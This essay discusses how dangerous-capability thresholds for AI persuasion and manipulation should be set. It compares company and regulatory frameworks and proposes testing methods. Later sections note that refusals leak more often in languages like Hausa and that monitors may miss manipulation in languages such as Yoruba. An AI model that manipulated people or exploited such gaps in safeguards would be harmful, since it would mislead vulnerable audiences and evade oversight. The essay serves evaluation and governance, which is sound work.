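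## What a dangerous-capability threshold for persuasion should include

An experiment like the one in Leeds and Lucknow measures how much a model persuades people in each city, but it doesn't establish how much persuasion is dangerous. A developer has to decide that in advance by setting a dangerous-capability threshold. OpenAI had such a threshold for persuasion and dropped it. Google DeepMind later adopted one for manipulation, but didn't specify a number or list any audiences.

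### OpenAI's persuasion levels and their removal

Under its first Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks from its models, OpenAI (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including persuasion. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, recalls that OpenAI had committed not to release a model while its risk remained high, and not to train one while its risk remained critical. A model at the high level was roughly as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", while one at the critical level could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that went against their interests.

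Read literally, the words "almost anyone" made the critical level depend on the audiences that were hardest to persuade. A model that could talk nearly every Briton into something, but few Indonesians, would not have reached that level, so a developer could have passed it even if it was extremely dangerous in Britain.

By 2026, models had arguably reached the old "high" level in Britain, where they out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers. They were still far below the "critical" level. Even in the petition experiments, they gained only about 20 extra signatures per 100 people, for causes that did not harm the signers.

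In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and the ability behind it must be measurable. The outcome must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria but did not specify which ones it fails.

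OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and standards for showing where content came from. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures the company would rely on instead: its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

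There is a good case for this position. A voter who hears a misleading argument can hear the reply the next day, whereas nobody can recall a released virus. Most persuasion also fades. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that only 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after five to ten months.

Mowshowitz objects that persuasion can be hard to undo because the people a model has persuaded may not want to undo it. A model at the old critical level could also persuade people that it was harmless. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion, but doubts that any response could cope with a model that strong, and wants developers to track the ability long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI also did not make persuasion a "Research Category", its label for risks that fall short of the criteria but still deserve work.

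The fact that changes in attitude fade helps OpenAI's case less than it seems to, because people can act before the change fades. Someone who votes because of a false claim can't take the vote back after they stop believing it. But no experiment has found a level of persuasive ability close to the one in Mowshowitz's most alarming scenario. Mowshowitz's more modest argument, that a developer should keep measuring persuasion, is stronger. Measuring costs little compared with training a model, and a developer that has stopped won't know when its reasons for stopping no longer hold.

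Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also complained that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). This matters for persuasion because, in the levers study, a second model trained to select replies made a small open model much more persuasive.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, still lists harmful manipulation as a risk. It defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including through influence operations and election interference. The framework describes three tiers of ability for cyber attacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The framework does not mention testing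 by language, culture or religion.

OpenAI's policy may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework after a new model, Astra, came close to the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still linked to the company's April 2025 announcement. Cybersecurity prompted the revision, so there is no particular reason to expect persuasion to return to the framework.

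### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach and announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts as people interact with it, enough that additional harm on a severe scale can reasonably be expected.

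Most of those phrases are open to the tester's interpretation. The definition gives no figure for "substantially", and it does not identify the high-stakes contexts or name a language, culture or religion. A developer could read it as covering a sectarian dispute in one Indian state, or could test only British election topics and still claim to have followed it.

The company sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to give warning before a model reaches it. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case before general release, which is a structured argument that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

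Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model because it thinks harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for dropping persuasion altogether. The two companies seem to disagree more about whether a policy on severe risks should cover slow, partly reversible harm than about how persuasion causes harm.

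The April 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not yet severe. They cover weapons, AI research and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend), but not manipulation. A model that shifted opinion by a few points in every country might therefore never reach a level that requires action. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says the new version improves on the last but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders. This reliance is a bigger problem for manipulation, because outsiders have no figure to check the company's judgement against.

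### European and Chinese frameworks

The EU's AI Act defines manipulation by its effect on a person's decisions, not by points on a scale. It bans systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses arising from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Its preamble gives ethnic and religious minorities as examples of people whose situation can make them vulnerable.

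The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, includes harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that signatories assess for their most capable models. It mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, which in EU law include religion, ethnic origin and language. A developer could reasonably take this as a reason to compare how persuasive a model is to audiences of different faiths, although the code's description of the risk does not specify such a test.

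OpenAI wrote its governance document to satisfy both this code and Californian law. Its definition of severe harm suits disasters better than persuasion. The definition includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a chatbot's false health advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 towns over a year, regulators would struggle to call that one incident.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the SafeWork framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. In the laboratory's first round of tests, most models fell in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none crossed a red line. Google DeepMind has not yet defined an intermediate level like the yellow line for manipulation.

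### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these frameworks have to rely on evidence mostly from people paid to talk to a chatbot. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied ordinary use in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

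Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

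The smaller effect could be zero or a few times larger than the estimate. If the groups were of similar size and people's earlier answers predicted their later ones well, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations. Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the open conversation's effect, so the contrast is convincing.

Exposure probably explains much of it:

average effect = share of people exposed × effect on those exposed

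The hidden campaign's average effect (0.034) was about 9% of the open conversation's (0.36), the same as if 9% of participants had had an open conversation and the rest had not been persuaded at all. Perhaps few people brought up the policy, or perhaps most did and a passing remark in answer to another question persuades much less than a debate.

These explanations have different implications for other audiences. Someone who rarely asks a chatbot about economic policy might ask it every week about fasting, marriage or a sick child. If half of a devout audience raised a subject and moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.18 standard deviations, or 4.5 points with a standard deviation of 25. But people may hold such beliefs more firmly than a view on economic policy, and may notice sooner when a chatbot keeps disagreeing with them. We can't tell from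 an experiment on one economic policy whether this resistance would outweigh the effect of raising the subject more often.

The gap between laboratory and everyday effects may vary by culture and subject, so it would be a mistake to divide the British laboratory results by ten and apply the answer everywhere. A developer could repeat the field experiment in a few locales with a harmless topic that people there often raise, such as cooking or saving money. The developer should also record how many users raise the topic and how often the chatbot argues its case, which would separate the two explanations.

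Kalla's conclusion also depends on who does the persuading. A political party that builds a chatbot has to attract users, but the owner of a popular assistant already has them. If 50 million people in a country used one assistant, a shift of 1 percentage point would change the answers of 500,000 of them. A threshold should specify whether it covers the risk from a company or government that controls such an assistant, or the risk from customers who misuse it.

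Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly for scepticism. Campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere have access to models that beat expert humans in studies, yet Tadepalli sees no evidence of AI persuasion working in the wild. This is a fair argument against very large effects, which should be easy to notice. It is a weaker argument against a shift of a percentage point or two, which nobody could detect from an election result, or against effects from a campaign in a language that few researchers monitor.

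### The average audience or the worst affected

Suppose a developer tests a model on five audiences and finds persuasive effects of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 14 points. With a threshold of 10 points, the model passes if the developer uses the average (6) but fails if the developer uses the peak (14).

Weighting the average by population can raise or lower it. The weighted average is 4.2 points if the fifth audience makes up 2% of users and 10 points if it makes up 60%. A small religious minority would hardly affect the weighted average, even if its members were by far the easiest to manipulate.

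For deliberate misuse, the model's largest effect on any one audience is a better basis for a threshold than its average effect, because someone who wants to inflame a dispute will target the audience that responds most. The average is still useful for estimating the total effect on everyone who uses the model.

The trouble with peaks is that chance produces them too. Suppose 20 audiences all have a true effect of 8 points, and the developer measures each with a standard error of 1.5. On average, the highest of 20 such estimates exceeds the true effect by about 1.87 standard errors:

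1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points

The highest result will therefore be about 10.8, even though the audiences do not differ. The chance that at least one of the 20 results exceeds the threshold of 10 is about 85%. The developer would then announce that it had found an especially vulnerable culture, although that audience scored highest only because its estimate had the largest error.

Retesting the highest-scoring audience with new participants solves most of this problem, because the luck that raised its first score won't affect the second. If the true effect is 8, a second test of the same size has about a 9% chance of producing an estimate above 10. With four times as many participants, the standard error halves to 0.75 and the chance falls to about 0.4%.

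The required sample size is manageable. With a standard deviation of 25 and a prior measure that correlates at 0.8 with the outcome, a standard error of 1.5 requires about 200 people in each of two groups per audience, or 8,000 people for 20 audiences. The larger fresh test adds 1,600 people. These samples are large enough to measure only the total persuasive effect. Estimating the gain from tailoring requires the larger samples calculated for Leeds and Lucknow.

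Retesting only the audiences that score above 10 would miss some dangerous cases. An audience with a true effect of 11 has about a 25% chance of scoring below 10 in the first round. If the developer retests every audience that scores above 8, the chance of missing it at that stage falls to about 2%. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work on a similar principle. If a model's true effect is about 8 for every audience, roughly half the audiences will need a second test, but that much testing is reasonable for a model so close to the limit.

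The developer can also adjust the first-round estimates by pulling extreme ones towards the average:

adjusted estimate = average + (estimate − average) × V ÷ (V + SE²)

V is the variance of the true effects across audiences, which the developer estimates from the results, and SE is the standard error. In the example with effects of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 14, a standard error of 1.5 gives a V of about 17.8, and the 14 shrinks only to 13.1. When all 20 audiences have the same true effect, V is close to zero and every estimate moves almost all the way to the average. Shrinking the estimates is a good way to choose which results to test again, but it is a poor substitute for a fresh test because with small samples it can hide an audience that really is different.

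The developer must choose the audiences before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone could keep dividing people by faith, age, region and schooling until they found a group with an alarming score.

### Which effect to count

A threshold should be based on the persuasive effect rather than the tailoring gain. A model that shifts opinion by 12 points with a generic message is more dangerous than one that shifts it by 1 point with a culturally tailored message, even if the second model's entire effect comes from tailoring. The tailoring gain can help developers decide which messages to test. If it is small in several distant cultures, they have some reason to test only generic messages, but if it is large, a test without local material will underestimate what a determined user could do.

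Developers should test the strongest version of the model that someone could realistically obtain for misuse. OpenAI already follows this principle for the risks it tracks, using the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. For a test in Hausa, this would mean giving the model Hausa sources and instructions written by a skilled local campaigner, rather than just a translated English prompt.

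Google DeepMind counts only harm that goes beyond what people could cause without generative AI. In terms of an experiment, this is:

uplift = model's persuasive effect − effect of the best alternative without AI

Two audiences can respond identically to a model and still face different additional risks, because the uplift depends on who would otherwise be persuading them. The uplift over elite debaters in Britain was 4.6 points. It could be negative where the alternative is a preacher the audience has known for years. In a small language for which nobody could previously afford a campaign, there may be no alternative, and the uplift is then the model's whole effect.

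The threshold should cover both beliefs and behaviour, but changing either one should be enough to meet it. Read strictly, Google DeepMind's phrase "beliefs and behavior" would exempt a model that got people to act without changing their opinions. In the petition experiments, effects on attitudes and on signing were not significantly correlated.

Measures of how much people like a model's advice are an even worse guide. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person, knowing which it was. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind changed donations. With about 150 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. ChatGPT-5.5 was also giving advice rather than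 following instructions to persuade. Claude Opus 4.6 had such instructions in the fundraising experiment, and it did increase gifts.

The threshold should also separate manipulation from harmless persuasion. A model that moves parents 12 points towards vaccination with accurate facts is persuasive, but it isn't manipulating anyone. In the conspiracy experiments, requiring GPT-4o to use accurate arguments made it much less persuasive when it argued for the theories, but hardly affected it when it argued against them. Testers could therefore base a manipulation threshold on how far a model's arguments move people towards false claims. They would have to choose claims that do little damage and correct them afterwards in the participant's own language.

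### Which languages and groups to cover

The country results from Google DeepMind's own study do not establish whether the AI's effect differed between India, Britain and the United States. A threshold policy should therefore name the locales and communities tested, so that no one treats a pass in British English as a pass worldwide.

The list of audiences to test can start with speakers of the languages that most users speak, but it should also include some small communities at high risk, such as a religious minority in a country with recent sectarian violence. Local organisations are better placed to suggest these communities than a developer in California or London.

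Some of the audiences on the test list should change with each release. Otherwise, a developer could train its models to behave well with the audiences it always tests. If one of 40 other audiences is unusually vulnerable and the developer picks five at random for each release, it has a 12.5% chance of testing that audience in any one release and about a 55% chance of doing so at least once in six releases. Rotating through them in order would cover all 40 in eight releases. Since models may change a lot in that time, developers also need a quick check that covers every language.

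Developers could count the checkable claims a model makes in each language. The number of claims predicted persuasion well in Britain, so a sudden rise in Hausa would be a reason to run the human test sooner. Google DeepMind already reassesses a model when a new version gains meaningful abilities that could undermine the earlier case for its safety. It could treat a large improvement in one language as such a change, even if English performance stays the same.

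For other risks, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. This is a sensible default for languages nobody has tested, but applying it strictly to persuasion would hold back every model, since no developer can test every community. A workable version would extend the safeguards to all languages as soon as a model crosses the threshold in any of them. If the model does not cross it in any tested language, developers would have to list the languages they did not test.

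### Cost and reach

A threshold in points ignores how hard it is to get people to listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a campaign using language models would spend between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful, but far smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

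The saving may be very different elsewhere, because the price of attention varies. A simple calculation is:

cost per person persuaded = cost of one conversation ÷ share of people persuaded

| Invented example | Cost of getting one person to talk | Share persuaded | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $3.00 | 5% | $60 |
| Country B | $0.30 | 2% | $15 |

The model is less than half as persuasive in country B as in country A, but a campaign with $1 million could persuade about 67,000 people in B and 17,000 in A. A threshold based only on effect size would wrongly rank A as the greater risk.

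Developers can't predict advertising prices years ahead, so the cost of reaching people makes a poor fixed limit. It would work better as a second figure alongside the persuasive effect, with a lower limit on the effect where reaching people is unusually cheap. The developer should also consider how widely its own assistant is used. If the assistant is already on most phones in a country, anyone who controls what it says can reach people there for almost nothing.

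### Safeguards in every language

Crossing a threshold normally leads to safeguards, so the final risk depends on whether they work in the language a misuser chooses. A developer can estimate this by making the same harmful requests in each language and counting how many get through:

remaining effect = persuasive effect × share of harmful requests that get through

| Invented example | Persuasive effect | Requests that get through | Remaining effect per request |
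|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 points | 5% | 0.6 points |
| Hindi | 10 points | 20% | 2.0 points |
| Hausa | 8 points | 40% | 3.2 points |

The model is most persuasive in English, but the greatest remaining risk is in Hausa. This assessment understates the risk if people can keep rewording a request until one version succeeds, so testers should also record how many attempts it takes.

Refusals can make a large difference where they work, as GPT-5.2's did in the English conspiracy experiments. But a developer can't assume that the same model would refuse as often in Tamil, or recognise when a requested "traditional story" is an attack on a local minority.

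OpenAI's approach to manipulation depends heavily on monitoring after release. Automated monitors have to recognise manipulation in each language, and staff have to understand the conversations the monitors flag. Model judges apply different standards to different languages when they score translations and summaries, so a low number of alerts in Yoruba could mean that there is little misuse or that the monitor detects manipulation poorly in Yoruba. Planting known examples of manipulation in the traffic and counting how many the monitor catches would show which explanation is right.

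OpenAI and Google DeepMind also consider what other companies' models can do. Google DeepMind may judge that releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one with weaker safeguards is already public. Even if that is true in English, it may not be true in Hausa if the new model is the first to write Hausa persuasively. The developer would then need stronger safeguards in Hausa than in English, although commercial priorities would lead it to build the English ones first.
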